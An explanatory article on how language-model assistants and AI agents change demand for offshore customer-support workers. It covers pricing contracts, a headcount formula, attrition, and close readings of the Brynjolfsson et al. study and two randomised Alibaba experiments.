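# Language model automation and the economies that depend on offshore customer support

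## How offshore customer support works and how AI changes the demand for workers

In offshore customer support, workers in one country serve customers in another country where wages are higher. For example, a worker in Manila or Bengaluru answers calls or chats from customers of a bank or software company in the United States. The Philippines is the leading location, with 1.68 million contact-centre employees in 2025, according to industry figures in Daily Tribune's *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (2026). India and a growing number of smaller economies compete for the same work.

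Companies began using language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce new text, in offshore customer support in the early 2020s. Some models help workers answer enquiries, and others answer customers directly. Both uses reduce the human labour needed for a given number of enquiries. This doesn't necessarily mean fewer jobs, because the number of enquiries and the places where companies choose to have people answer them also change.

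### From the customer to the worker abroad

A customer with a problem usually begins in an app, on a website or with a phone menu. Routing software sorts the enquiry by subject and language and puts it in a queue. A support agent, usually a first-line one, takes it from the queue and follows a written procedure for common matters such as a lost password or a late parcel. If the procedure doesn't cover the problem, or the remedy needs more authority or technical knowledge than first-line staff have, the agent passes the case to a specialist. Specialists cost more and spend longer on each case.

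Outsourcing vendors often employ the workers who provide offshore support. The vendor recruits and trains the staff and runs the site on behalf of a client, the company whose customers need help. Concentrix is one of the largest vendors. Its fiscal 2025 *Form 10-K*, an annual filing with the US securities regulator, reports about 455,000 staff in 74 countries and more than 2,000 clients. A client can instead open and staff its own office abroad, known as a captive centre or global capability centre. Concentrix lists these centres among the ways it could lose business. Some clients do both. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studies a large American software company that employs some of its support agents directly and others through outside firms. Most of the agents in the study worked in offices in the Philippines, answering technical questions from small-business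 owners in the United States.

A phone call takes a support agent's full attention, and accent and line quality matter. In chat, an agent can keep several conversations open at once. Chats at the software company lasted 40 minutes on average, but an agent with two open at a time spends only about 20 minutes working on each. Handle time, the working time an agent spends on one contact, is therefore shorter than the chat itself.

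### The wage gap and the contracts built on it

For *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), Jabarian and Henkel worked with a company that recruits Philippine support agents for large American and European clients. The jobs paid 16,000 to 25,000 pesos a month, or about $280 to $435. Full-time work at the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour pays about $1,260 a month, roughly three to four and a half times as much, and many American support agents earn well above the minimum.

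The same pay is respectable by local standards. Full-time employees in Philippine establishments with ten or more workers averaged 21,544 pesos a month in 2024, according to the official survey reported in BusinessWorld's *PHL monthly full-time wage averages P21,544* (2025). An entry-level support job therefore pays about the average for full-time employees of all experience levels. Offshore support depends on wages that attract local applicants but are still low enough to attract clients.

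Vendors charge for this labour in several ways, and the pricing method determines who gains when software saves time. If the client pays per worker or per hour, a vendor that shortens its calls has fewer hours to bill, so the saving goes to the client. If the client pays per contact, the vendor keeps the saving, at least until the client renegotiates, but loses revenue on every contact that the client's own software resolves. Under outcome-based pricing, the client pays a fee for each resolved case or business result, so the vendor can profit from automating the work but bears the cost of failures.

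Vendors still mostly use the older pricing methods. Concentrix earns about 99% of its revenue from charges based on staffing hours or the number of customer transactions, and performance bonuses and penalties generally account for less than 1%. Clients can usually leave with 30 to 90 days' notice and may guarantee no minimum volume, but vendors hire staff in advance based on forecasts. If a client automates a third of its enquiries, the vendor can lose that revenue within a quarter and still be paying the workers who handled them.

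### AI assistance and AI agents

The software that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied is an example of AI assistance. It monitored each chat and suggested replies to the support agent, who stayed responsible for the conversation and could ignore the suggestions. Every chat still needed an agent, but agents could get through more chats.

An AI agent is a program that deals with the customer and carries out the steps itself. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes several at Nubank, a digital bank. The language model reads the customer's message, picks a tool, reads what the tool returns and decides what to do next. It repeats this until it finishes, fails or needs more from the customer. Such programs often have only five to fifteen tools. When a bank card has not arrived, the program retrieves the delivery data and asks questions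 that depend on the type of address. If that does not solve the problem, it offers a replacement, which it can order through the bank's own systems. When its confidence is low, it hands the customer to a human, ideally with the whole conversation attached.

Nubank tracks the fraction of support needs that customers settle through automated channels without reaching a human, which is essentially the automated resolution share. A new version of the card-delivery program raised it by 29 percentage points over earlier versions. But the measure depends partly on when a company hands customers over to staff, so two companies with the same software could report quite different figures. Gupta and colleagues note that a company can usually raise satisfaction by sending hard cases and frustrated customers straight to staff, though this lowers the automated share.

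Support work is clearly exposed to both kinds of software. Exposure is the degree to which AI could do or change a job's tasks. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the measures in use and concluded that they assess whether automation is technically feasible, but leave out the economic, legal and social factors that affect how likely it is and how fast it happens. For example, a program may be able to explain a refund but not issue one, because the client's old billing system gives it no way to do so. Displacement is a fall in the demand for human work caused by automation, and it includes both dismissals and the loss of hiring that would otherwise have happened.

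### The arithmetic of headcount

A short identity connects the software to the number of jobs:

L = V(1 − s)h / u

Here L is the number of support agents, V is the number of customer contacts a month, s is the automated resolution share, h is the handle time in minutes for each contact that reaches a human, and u is the number of productive minutes one worker supplies in a month. The numerator is the total human work in minutes, and dividing it by u gives the number of workers needed. AI assistance mainly affects h, while AI agents mainly affect s.

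A hypothetical client receives a million contacts a month, and each takes ten minutes to handle. Each worker supplies 6,000 productive minutes a month, or 100 hours. This is well below a full month's paid time because training, breaks, leave and waiting for the next contact take up the rest. Without automation, the client needs ten million minutes of work a month, or about 1,667 workers. The table varies one or two of these quantities at a time.

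| Case | s | h (minutes) | Workers needed | Growth in V that restores 1,667 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 10.0 | 1,667 | none |
| AI assistance, 15% more contacts per hour | 0 | 8.7 | 1,449 | 15% |
| AI agent settles 30%, the rest take as long as before | 0.30 | 10.0 | 1,167 | 43% |
| AI agent settles 30%, the rest take 20% longer | 0.30 | 12.0 | 1,400 | 19% |
| AI agent as in the previous row, plus 15% from assistance | 0.30 | 10.4 | 1,217 | 37% |

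If the number of contacts stays the same, a productivity gain of 15%, roughly what Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured, removes 13% of jobs, because each contact takes 1/1.15 of the time it did before. Automating 30% of contacts removes only 16% of jobs if the remaining contacts take 20% longer. On these numbers, a fairly successful AI agent that handles contacts itself does not cut headcount much more than a good AI assistant that helps workers.

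When software takes over the easier contacts, those left for staff should take longer on average, even if nobody works more slowly. Suppose a company handles 1 million contacts averaging 10 minutes each, and software takes over 300,000 that averaged a little over five minutes. Staff then handle 700,000 contacts averaging 12 minutes, so their total work falls from 10 million minutes to 8.4 million, or by 16%. Concentrix reports that automation takes the less complex contacts in its own business and leaves its staff with harder ones that last longer. An announcement that software now handles 30% of enquiries is therefore weak evidence that the company needs 30% fewer people.

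The automated share can also mislead if it counts customers who gave up or who came back later with the same problem. If one in ten of the 300,000 contacts that seemed settled returns and reaches a human, staff handle 730,000 contacts and the client needs 1,460 workers instead of 1,400. Any claim about automated resolution should therefore include figures for repeat contacts, meaning customers who return with the same problem within a set period.

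The same quantities give the wage cost of a contact. At 6,000 productive minutes a month, ten minutes of a Philippine support agent's time costs about 47 to 73 US cents in wages at the pay that Jabarian and Henkel report, compared with about $2.10 at the US federal minimum wage. The vendor's full price is higher because it also covers supervisors, premises and profit. Even so, an AI agent can save a lot of money when it replaces a worker in Ohio but rather little when it replaces one in Manila. Low wages give offshore workers some protection, but how much depends on the price of the software, which the identity leaves out.

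### Shrinking without dismissals

Call centres lose staff quickly even in good years. Another vendor, TaskUs, has about 65,500 staff, 58% of them in the Philippines. Its annual filing, *Form 10-K*, gives a voluntary attrition rate of 26.6% for 2025 among employees with more than 180 days' service. Across the Philippine industry, voluntary attrition was 36% in 2021 and 31% in 2022, according to a survey reported in The Philippine Star's *Contact centers post slowing attrition rate* (2024). The same survey put involuntary attrition at 14.1% in 2022, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Attrition rates in PH contact center firms continue to go down*.

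An employer with that much turnover can shrink without dismissing anyone by hiring less. If the client in the example stopped recruiting and its workers left at the TaskUs rate, headcount would fall from 1,667 to 1,400 in a little under seven months. If it spread the cut over a year, it would still be recruiting, because more than 400 people would leave and it would cut only 267 jobs. The loss would fall on applicants who never got an offer, and they are hard to count.

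There is good evidence of this kind of adjustment in programming. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) examined firms whose scheduled contract reviews led them to adopt GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers, earlier than they otherwise would have. Quarterly technical hiring fell by 29% at those firms, with no meaningful change in departures. Total technical headcount did not change in the first year either, because new hires are few compared with existing staff. Call centres replace staff much faster, so a 29% cut in hiring at one that loses 26.6% of its staff a year would reduce headcount by almost 8% in twelve months.

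However, people leave support jobs partly because other employers, often other call centres, are hiring. If the whole industry recruits less, attrition will probably fall, and an employer that still wants a smaller workforce may have to dismiss some workers.

### What can add the work back

Cheaper service can raise the volume of contacts. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe the general mechanism, in which productivity gains lower prices and employment can grow if buyers respond by purchasing much more. This effect is less direct in customer support than in most markets because customers rarely pay for a call, so most don't see the lower price. The client has to pass the saving on, for example by opening a chat line where it had only a help page or by answering in more languages. Some of the new contacts will also be easy enough for the software to resolve by itself, so V and s rise together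 and the human workload may hardly change. The 19% in the table assumes that the software handles no more than 30% of the added contacts.

Work can also move offshore from rich countries. A company that automates simple enquiries at home may send the harder ones to a vendor abroad, and AI can make that easier. One Concentrix product, for example, makes support agents' pronunciation clearer and suppresses background noise. Philippine employment in the industry rose every year from 2016 to 2025, according to trade-association data reported by Fortune. This is consistent with offshoring having outweighed any displacement so far, but rising demand for support could also explain it. Jobs that move to the Philippines are a gain there, but much of that gain is a loss elsewhere. Work can also leave an offshore country. The reasons TaskUs lists for losing contracts include clients taking work in-house,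 moving it to cheaper locations and relying more on AI, so a fall in one country's headcount may have any of these causes.

Finally, vendors take on new kinds of work. At TaskUs, services for AI developers, such as labelling images and evaluating language model output, grew from 14% of revenue in 2024 to 18% in 2025, while customer support fell from 61% to 56%. Total revenue rose by 19%, so support revenue still grew by about 9% and AI services revenue by roughly half. Revenue is an imperfect measure of jobs, and the new jobs may not go to the same people. Some of the language model work requires knowledge of biology, chemistry, mathematics or programming, which a first-line support agent may not have.

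## An AI assistant for chat support workers, mostly in the Philippines

Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured a 15% productivity gain from an AI assistant in what was, to their knowledge, the first study of generative AI at scale in a real workplace. Beginners and weaker performers gained most, and the best workers gained almost nothing. The data end in June 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The researchers circulated a working paper in April 2023, and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the finished study in 2025 with new analyses and some changed figures.

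### The company, its support agents and the tool

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't name the company, which sells business software, but their appendix includes the prompt they used to sort chats by topic, which contains the phrase "the Intuit customer support team". Half of all chats were about either payroll and taxes or account access.

The data cover 5,172 support agents and about three million chats, starting in September 2019. About 89% of the agents worked outside the United States, and four outsourcing vendors supplied the agents the company didn't employ directly. In the 2023 version, the figures were 5,179 agents and 83% abroad. Whichever agent was free took the next chat, regardless of difficulty, and agents spent most of each chat working out what was wrong. Turnover is so high that the company considers anyone with more than six months' service very experienced.

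A second company, which sells AI software for customer support, built the assistant on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. It trained the model further on past chats, each labelled with results such as whether the agent had solved the problem and how long that took. It gave more weight to chats by top performers. Much of what good agents do, such as judging when to ask another question or how to calm someone down, is hard to write down as rules, and the developers hoped the model would learn it from examples. They also trained the model to favour sympathetic wording and relevant technical documents.

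The tool gave agents suggested replies and links to the company's documentation. In an example from the 2023 version of the paper, a business owner can't track employees' hours during business trips. If the owner has the premium product, the feature should work and the agent has to find the fault. The standard product doesn't include the feature, so the owner would need to upgrade. The tool kept track of which product the customer had mentioned earlier, which could save a beginner from looking for a fault that didn't exist. It offered nothing on topics where it had too little training data, and on a normal day 30 to 40% of chats got no suggestions.

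### What the rollout can establish

The company ran a pilot with about 50 support agents in August 2020 and gave the tool to roughly half of them, chosen at random. The main rollout followed that autumn and winter. Agents had to attend a three-hour online session before getting access, and only two people ran these sessions. The company had capped its spending, so once it reached the limit, new users got access only when existing ones left. Managers decided when each agent attended, and they usually sent members of the same team to different sessions to avoid disrupting service. The average share of a team with access rose from 5% in October 2020 to 70% in January 2021.

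People doing the same job in the same office therefore got the tool in different months, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these differences in timing. Their method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in an agent's output after receiving the tool and subtracts the change over the same months among agents who didn't yet have it. As a regression for agent i in month t:

resolutions per hour(i, t) = α(i) + δ(t) + β·AI(i, t) + γ·tenure(i, t) + ε(i, t)

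The α term accounts for lasting differences between agents, δ for anything that affects everyone in a given month, such as tax season, and the tenure term for improvement with practice. The variable AI equals one once the agent has access to the tool and zero otherwise, so β is the estimated effect of access. The α term is important here because managers didn't choose at random which agents got the tool. Agents who eventually got it were resolving 2.0 problems an hour beforehand, compared with 1.7 for those who never did.

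The method assumes that the two groups' results would have changed in parallel without the tool. If managers picked people who were about to improve anyway, or if trouble at one site happened to end in the month its training began, the estimate would wrongly include those gains in the software's effect. Randomisation would have ruled out both, apart from chance. A chart in *Measuring the Productivity Impact of Generative AI*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, shows estimates close to zero in the months before access. That is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a change that happened at the same time as the tool's arrival. The randomised pilot doesn't settle the matter either, because the researchers had no record of who was in its control group. They instead compared the 22 pilot users in their data with all agents who didn't have the tool, which loses most of the benefit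 of randomising.

The estimate of β moves around with the method:

| Comparison | Extra resolutions per hour |
|---|---|
| Allowing only for month and location | 0.47 |
| Also allowing for differences between agents | 0.37 |
| Also allowing for months in the job (preferred) | 0.30 |
| Preferred, with busier agents counting for more | 0.25 |
| The 22 pilot users against all agents without access | 0.20 |
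| Using the team's first start date in place of the agent's own | 0.55 |
| Four newer difference-in-differences methods | 0.22 to 0.58 |

The published 15% is the measured effect, 0.30 in the third row, divided by 1.97, the average before access. The 2023 version reported 13.8% for the same effect because it divided by the average for the whole sample, including months when people already had the tool. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 12% to 19% around the published figure.

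The standard regression partly compares agents who get the tool later with agents who already have it, a known weakness that the newer methods avoid. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the results similar, and all of them are clearly positive, but they range from 11% to 29%. The estimate in the sixth row removes the effect of managers choosing which individuals within a team get the tool. It is larger than the main figure, so favouritism towards strong workers probably didn't inflate that figure.

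The headline estimates, for resolutions per hour, use data from only 2,163 of the 5,172 agents in the sample because the outsourcing vendors didn't consistently record whether chats ended in a solution. The firm's measure of a solution does consider the customer's later contacts as well as the text of the chat, so it should catch some problems that came back.

A gain of 10% to 30% seems well supported for this workplace, and 15% is a reasonable middle-to-low figure. For planning staff numbers, the better guide may be the row that gives busier agents more weight, which shows a gain of about 10% of the weighted average. Even this is large for office technology. In *Generative AI boost can boost productivity without replacing workers*, an article from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, Brynjolfsson said companies are often happy with 1 or 2 percent from a new system.

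### Where the extra output came from

The average chat became 3.7 minutes shorter, down about 9% from 43 minutes. Agents completed 0.37 more chats an hour, up about 15% from 2.4. Shorter chats alone would not account for that rise, so agents must also have had more chats open at once. Each chat took a little under 22 minutes of an agent's working time, down from about 25. The share of chats that ended in a solution rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82%, which is too small a change to distinguish from zero, and the customer satisfaction score didn't change.

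To see who benefited, Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked agents against others at the same employer on speed, problem resolution and customer satisfaction over the previous three months. They estimated the effect separately for each fifth of the ranking, and again by length of service.

| Skill ranking before the tool | Extra resolutions per hour | Time in the job before the tool | Extra resolutions per hour |
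|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 0.53 | Under 1 month | 0.71 |
| Second | 0.32 | 1 to 2 months | 0.39 |
| Third | 0.30 | 3 to 6 months | 0.36 |
| Fourth | 0.26 | 7 to 12 months | 0.34 |
| Highest fifth | 0.02 | Over 12 months | 0.03 |

The gain is 36% for the least skilled fifth of workers. The figure was 35% in the April 2023 version and 34%, for novice and low-skilled workers, in the abstract of a later working paper. The estimates by skill control for time in the job, and those by time in the job control for skill, so the tool seems to have helped weak performers who weren't new as well as new workers who weren't weak. Part of this pattern could be chance, since workers ranked last after a bad quarter tend to recover. But chance should also have pulled the top group's output down towards the average, and in the raw figures output rose in the top, middle and bottom thirds.

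The best fifth of agents handled slightly more chats, but fewer of them ended in a solution and customers were a little less satisfied. Both declines were small but statistically significant. In the final manuscript, agents with more than a year on the job had similar declines, but in the 2023 version only their customer satisfaction fell. The suggestions may have distracted agents who already knew what to do, or led them to accept a passable reply when they would have written a better one. Randomised experiments at Alibaba later gave contrasting results for top performers.

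New agents also improved faster with the tool. Without it, they started at about 1.8 resolutions an hour and took eight to ten months to reach 2.5. Those who had it from the start reached 2.5 in two months and passed 3 after five. A third group got access in its fifth month and then began improving at the faster rate. Turnover is so high that agents who stay eight months are unusual, so the comparison is partly between different kinds of people, but that doesn't easily explain why the third group sped up once it had the tool.

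### Rare problems

A language model usually does best on subjects with plenty of training data, which here were payroll and passwords, but agents know those subjects well too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Google's Gemini model to classify the chats by topic, then grouped the topics by how common they were. Chats on the most common topics, half of the total, became about 11% shorter with the tool. The reduction was 14% for moderately rare topics (75th to 90th percentile of rarity) and 12% for the rarest tenth.

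They conclude that the software helps most on topics where it has seen enough examples and the worker hasn't. The benefit is less than two percentage points smaller for very rare topics than for moderately rare ones, and the margins of error are wide enough that the difference could be chance. The evidence on each agent's own experience is stronger. Holding a topic's overall frequency constant, chats became 14% shorter on the topics an agent had met least and 10% shorter on those the agent had met most. This analysis isn't in the 2023 version of the paper.

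The result makes it harder to predict which work software will take over first. An employer that wants to automate chats completely would start with the common, simple ones, where the model is most reliable, but one that wants to help its staff would find bigger savings per chat on less familiar problems.

### Learning or dependence

Agents followed 38% of the suggestions on average, either copying the text or typing something very close to it. Those who followed the fewest in their first month still resolved about 10% more problems an hour, and those who followed the most gained close to 25%. People weren't assigned to follow suggestions, so those who followed more may have differed in other ways. Agents who had been doubtful followed more suggestions over time, perhaps because they found them useful. But the top performers also followed more, even though the quality of their work had slipped.

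The software's outages are a better test of whether agents learned from it. It failed now and then for minutes or hours; on 10 September 2020 an engineer crashed it by running a load test. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that chats during outages were 15 to 25% shorter than before the agents had the tool, compared with 10 to 15% shorter when it was working. If agents had come to depend on the suggestions, they should have slowed down without them. The improvement during outages appeared mainly after some weeks of use and among the third of agents who had followed the suggestions most closely.

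This is the weakest of the main findings, because outages were rare and the weekly estimates vary widely. Five weeks after adoption, chats during outages were 0.8 minutes longer than just before adoption. A week later they were 7.8 minutes shorter than that baseline, and by week twelve they were 2.0 minutes shorter, with a standard error of 3.0. Chats in this comparison had also become about two minutes shorter between the tenth and second weeks before adoption, so some of the apparent learning may be a continuation of that trend. The 2023 version had no outage analysis and didn't use the term "learning curve", on the grounds that it couldn't separate learning from following advice.

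I think some learning is likely among people who tried the suggestions and saw how customers reacted.

 

An outage of a few hours can't show what happens to someone who works without the tool for months, though. It also provides little evidence about people who had the tool from their first day, because they have no earlier record for comparison. These workers are the most likely to depend on it.

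### Wording, customers and turnover

If the software spreads the habits of good agents, weaker agents should start to write like them. To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues converted chats into lists of numbers that represent meaning and style, then scored their similarity from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical in meaning). Without the tool, chats by the strongest and weakest fifths of agents scored 0.55 against each other, month after month, and with it they scored 0.61. An agent's own chats from different months score only 0.67, so the gap between the groups narrowed by about half. Most of the change came from the weaker agents. Changes in what customers asked about could also affect these scores, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

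Gemini also rated the agents' English higher. On a five-point scale for sounding like a native speaker of American English, scores rose by 0.25 for agents in the Philippines and 0.16 for those in the United States, from averages already around 4.6. A typical sign of a non-native speaker is "Have a blessed day", which is correct English but an unusual way for an American company to sign off. The scores apply to the messages customers received, many of them drafted by the software, so they don't establish that any agent's own English improved. But a client choosing where to place its chat work may care only about the messages.

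Customers became more polite. On a scale from −1 to 1, the tone of their messages rose by 0.18 from an average of 0.14, and the share of chats in which they asked for a manager fell by 0.9 percentage points from an average of 3.8%. This is a real improvement for workers who put up with swearing and messages in capital letters, often on night shifts. Oddly, satisfaction scores stayed flat. Only some customers answer the satisfaction surveys, so the scores may miss a change in mood, or perhaps warmer wording made the chats more pleasant without making customers happier with the result.

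The turnover result needs the most caution. Agents with the tool were 8.7 percentage points less likely to leave in a given month, and the reduction was greatest among newer staff. But this regression can't control for lasting differences between agents, because each agent leaves only once, and the result may partly reflect managers giving the tool to people they expected to stay. Average turnover in the sample is also strangely high, at 29% of agents a month. That rate would replace almost the whole workforce within a year, while the industry estimate that the researchers cite is 60% a year. The measure probably counts seasonal staff and people who moved to other work as leavers.

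### Who gets paid for the knowledge

The top performers supplied the most valuable training examples and got almost no productivity gain in return. The 2023 version of the paper says that high-skill workers "are not compensated for these contributions". The researchers had no data on individual pay, so they couldn't check whether these workers were rewarded indirectly.

The bonus system makes a lasting increase in pay unlikely. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20 to 40% of take-home pay. According to the 2023 version, bonuses depended on how an agent performed relative to others, so a top performer's bonus would shrink as the software helped colleagues catch up. According to the final manuscript, bonuses depended on reaching set targets. More agents would then earn them at first, but managers told Brynjolfsson and colleagues that companies commonly raise the targets when too many agents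 reach them.

The saving per worker is modest. A 15% productivity gain saves 13% of working time, which is worth about $36 to $57 a month at the Philippine wages that Jabarian and Henkel report, before the cost of the software. If an employer shared a tenth of that saving among the best fifth of its agents, each would get a raise of about 6.5%, but a vendor that bills by the hour has no such saving to share.

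An employer could reply that it already pays for the hours in which agents write these chats, and that call centres have long used good calls to coach beginners. But the software reaches thousands of colleagues rather than the few in a coaching session, and it keeps working after the person who wrote the original replies has left. Employers also have a practical reason to pay. If the best agents increasingly accept suggestions, they write fewer original replies, which leaves less material for training later versions of the software when products change. No decline had appeared by the end of the study. Agents who joined late and got a newer version gained about as much in their first month as early users did, but a few months is a short time for such a problem to develop. One manager said that some contact centres already have skilled agents review the software's suggestions and write better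 ones, which at least makes the contribution a task an employer could pay for.

### What follows for jobs

Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the company could handle the same number of problems with 12% fewer worker-hours, but they don't know whether it did. They had no data on wages, total employment or the kind of people it hired afterwards, and better service might have brought in customers who had previously avoided asking for help. *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (2026), a review by the International Labour Organization (ILO), found that large-scale job displacement remained limited across the countries it covered, but this is weak evidence about one company's support staff.

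The effect on recruitment could be larger than 12%. If agents resolve more problems and also stay longer, the company needs fewer replacements for both reasons. But a beginner who reaches full speed in two months is cheaper to hire. Faster training and more American-sounding English could bring more chat work to the Philippines, or let a country with a less experienced workforce compete for the work the Philippines has now. A smaller gap between beginners and veterans also gives the company less reason to pay veterans more.

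The tool is several generations out of date. Its advice came largely from the company's own best agents, so they had little to learn from it. Their near-zero gain is probably the result least likely to hold for current models, which have far more knowledge of their own. The larger gains for beginners are more likely to last, provided companies still assign chats to beginners.

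## Two randomised experiments at Alibaba, first assisting workers and then replacing part of their work

In the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, managers chose the order in which workers received the software. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, instead assigned its tools at random in two experiments on Taobao, its main shopping site. In early 2024 it gave some support agents an assistant that drafted replies. That August it let an AI agent answer some customers directly while workers supervised. Chats became about 1% shorter in the first experiment and 3% shorter in the second, so neither suggests large job losses. The experiments are more useful for studying service quality, because Alibaba recorded both how customers rated a chat and whether they came back with the same problem.

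### An assistant that drafts the first replies

The first experiment covered chats about refunds, returns, exchanges and repairs. A Taobao customer with such a problem first uses a simple chatbot, which offers a solution from a fixed list. If that fails, a matching program passes the chat to a support agent, who follows written procedures and usually has two or three chats open at once. The new tool ran on Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models. It showed the agent one line diagnosing the problem, such as that the customer was asking about an exchange, and another suggesting a next step, such as offering to speed it up. The agent could send either line with one click, edit it or ignore it.

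*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses the experiment, which involved 5,940 agents with less than a year in the job. Alibaba gave 2,895 of them the tool for four weeks from 23 January 2024. The data cover 2.56 million chats from those four weeks and the four weeks before. Before the experiment, the two groups didn't differ significantly on any of 24 measures, including age, chat length and customer ratings.

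Agents often ignored the tool. On an average day, an agent with access used a suggestion in 29% of chats. About 18% of agents never used one, and 6% used one in every chat. In a survey five months later, two-thirds of respondents said they tended to follow suggestions at busy times, but in the experiment's logs, agents used suggestions slightly less when they had more chats open.

### The effect of access and the effect of use

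With usage this low, access to the tool has a much smaller effect than using it. Random assignment measures the effect of access directly, because the two groups started out alike and served the same customers in the same weeks.

The effect of use is harder to measure because agents chose when to use it. The heavier users were newer and had lower ratings to start with, so a simple comparison of users with non-users would make the tool look harmful. Ni and colleagues instead relied only on the random assignment. Access raised the usage rate from zero to about 23% on days with customer ratings, and it raised the average rating by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. If the whole improvement came from the chats in which agents used a suggestion, the effect per chat must be larger in proportion:

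effect of use = effect of access on the rating / effect of access on usage = 0.042 / 0.228 = 0.184 points

Economists call this a local average treatment effect. It applies to agents who used the tool because they had access to it, and gives no information about the 18% who never used it.

| Outcome | Typical level | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | 36 seconds | −7.9% | −27.6% |
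| Chat duration | 466 seconds | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer rating, 1 to 5 | 3.46 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Ratings of 1 or 2 | 35% | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Repeat contact within three days | 38% | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |

The last column depends on the assumption that access makes no difference unless the agent sends or edits a suggestion. An agent who reads the diagnosis and then types their own reply counts as a non-user. If reading alone helps, the calculation attributes the benefit to too few chats and overstates the effect of each use. Ni and colleagues found no significant change among agents who never used the tool, which is reassuring, though those agents may not have been reading the suggestions. The figures for access don't need this assumption and are the better guide for an employer deciding whether to buy such a tool.

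The time savings are also small. The 1.1% reduction in handle time saves about five seconds per chat. At the American software company, where output per hour rose by 15%, chats became about 9% shorter. One likely reason for the difference is that the Taobao tool helped mainly with the opening of a chat, and identifying the problem took only 36 seconds on average. Much of the remaining time can go on contacting the seller or waiting for another system to approve a refund. Taobao's agents also already had a panel of customer details and a searchable library of replies. When Ni and colleagues divided the agents into five groups by past ratings, they found that no group handled significantly more chats a day with the tool. If the number of contacts stayed the same, a 1.1% cut in handle time would remove about 1% of jobs.

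### Why ratings rose and repeat contacts didn't fall

The tool improved the conversation but gave agents no new remedies, because Taobao's procedures determine what an agent may offer and these stayed the same throughout the experiment. A customer whose refund request fell outside the rules would still be refused, though sooner and with a clearer explanation.

The chat records fit this account. When agents used the tool, they replied 5.5% faster and sent more messages for each one they received. Customers uploaded fewer pictures and wrote shorter messages, and more of those messages were a simple "yes" or "okay". Agents spent as long typing as before, so they weren't just leaving the work to the software.

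The estimated effect of access on repeat contacts has a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points either way, which rules out a large improvement or decline in resolution. Repeat contacts also affect how many staff are needed. If every contact, including a repeat, has a 38% chance of leading to another, each problem produces an average of 1/(1 − 0.38), or about 1.6, contacts. Lowering that chance by one percentage point would remove about 1.6% of all contacts, which would reduce the work by more than the tool did by shortening chats.

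Repeat contacts are an imperfect measure of resolution because a customer who gives up counts as a success, while one who returns to ask when the money will arrive may count as a failure even if the agent did everything right. Ratings are also imperfect because customers rated only 15% of chats. Random assignment removes much of both problems because they affect both groups equally, unless the tool changes how many customers give up or which customers leave ratings.

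### The best-rated workers

To compare results by skill, Ni and colleagues ranked agents by their customer ratings in the four weeks before the experiment. The table shows the effects of access, and "n.s." marks estimates that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Earlier ratings | Chats using a suggestion | Change in rating | Change in chat duration | Change in repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
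| Lowest fifth | 39% | +0.81 | −5.7% | 0.0 points (n.s.) |
| Second | 25% | +0.19 | −1.6% (n.s.) | −0.1 points (n.s.) |
| Third | 22% | +0.08 | −2.3% | −0.2 points (n.s.) |
| Fourth | 18% | −0.02 (n.s.) | +0.3% (n.s.) | −0.3 points (n.s.) |
| Highest fifth | 18% | −0.28 | +1.3% (n.s.) | +0.9 points |

Ni and colleagues think the best agents got worse because the tool led them to multitask more across chats. In chats where these agents used it, they spent about 27% more time in other chats, although this estimate is only marginally significant. Half of these switches were to chats still in their opening stage. The agents' replies in the original chat became 9% slower, and the delays came late in the conversation, after the tool had finished assisting. Repeat contacts within ten minutes rose by 3.5 percentage points, while later ones didn't rise significantly. It looks like customers lost patience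 with slow chats and started again.

In Tuck School of Business' *How Gen AI Can Boost Customer Service*, Lauren Lu, one of the researchers, had earlier suggested a simpler reason, that the tool's advice was less sophisticated than what the best agents would have come up with themselves. The newer analysis offers little support for this. Although the best agents used suggestions less than half as often as the weakest, the software's diagnosis matched the agent's own classification about equally often in both groups. But the categories are broad, and about 77% of chats were about refunds, so a match doesn't show that the suggested reply was as good as the agent's own.

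Chance may also exaggerate these differences, as it may have in the American study. The ranking relied on about 37 rated chats per agent, and luck alone would typically move an agent's average by 0.3 points. The control group could show how far ratings at the top and bottom would have drifted back without the tool. However, as tabulated in the paper, the regressions by skill adjust for each agent and each day but include no separate trend for each fifth of agents. Among agents with the tool, average ratings in the bottom fifth rose by 0.80 points, and the estimated effect of the tool is 0.81, so the estimate does not subtract the recovery that chance alone would produce.

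The implied effects of using the tool are also hard to believe. They would mean that, on a five-point scale, the weakest agents gained 2.1 points per chat and the strongest lost 1.5, from software that mostly supplies an opening diagnosis and proposal. The weakest agents probably did benefit, since they used the tool most, but by less than the table suggests. The decline among the strongest agents is uncertain. These "top performers" were also beginners by most standards, since agents in the experiment averaged four months in the job.

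### An AI agent with a worker on watch

The August 2024 experiment went beyond assisting workers and gave some of their chats to an AI agent. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers 647 workers and 680,676 chats. From 15 to 31 August, 302 of these workers, chosen at random, supervised the agent on standard problems and handled the rest of their chats themselves. The other 345 handled all their chats themselves. The first two weeks of August served as the baseline.

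The AI agent inferred the problem from the order and earlier chats, asked the customer questions and then followed the same written procedures as the workers. One program monitored the chat for signs of frustration and another for requests the agent could not handle. Either could hand the chat to the supervising worker, who could also step in without an alert. Only 5.8% of chats in the study were standard enough for the agent to handle.

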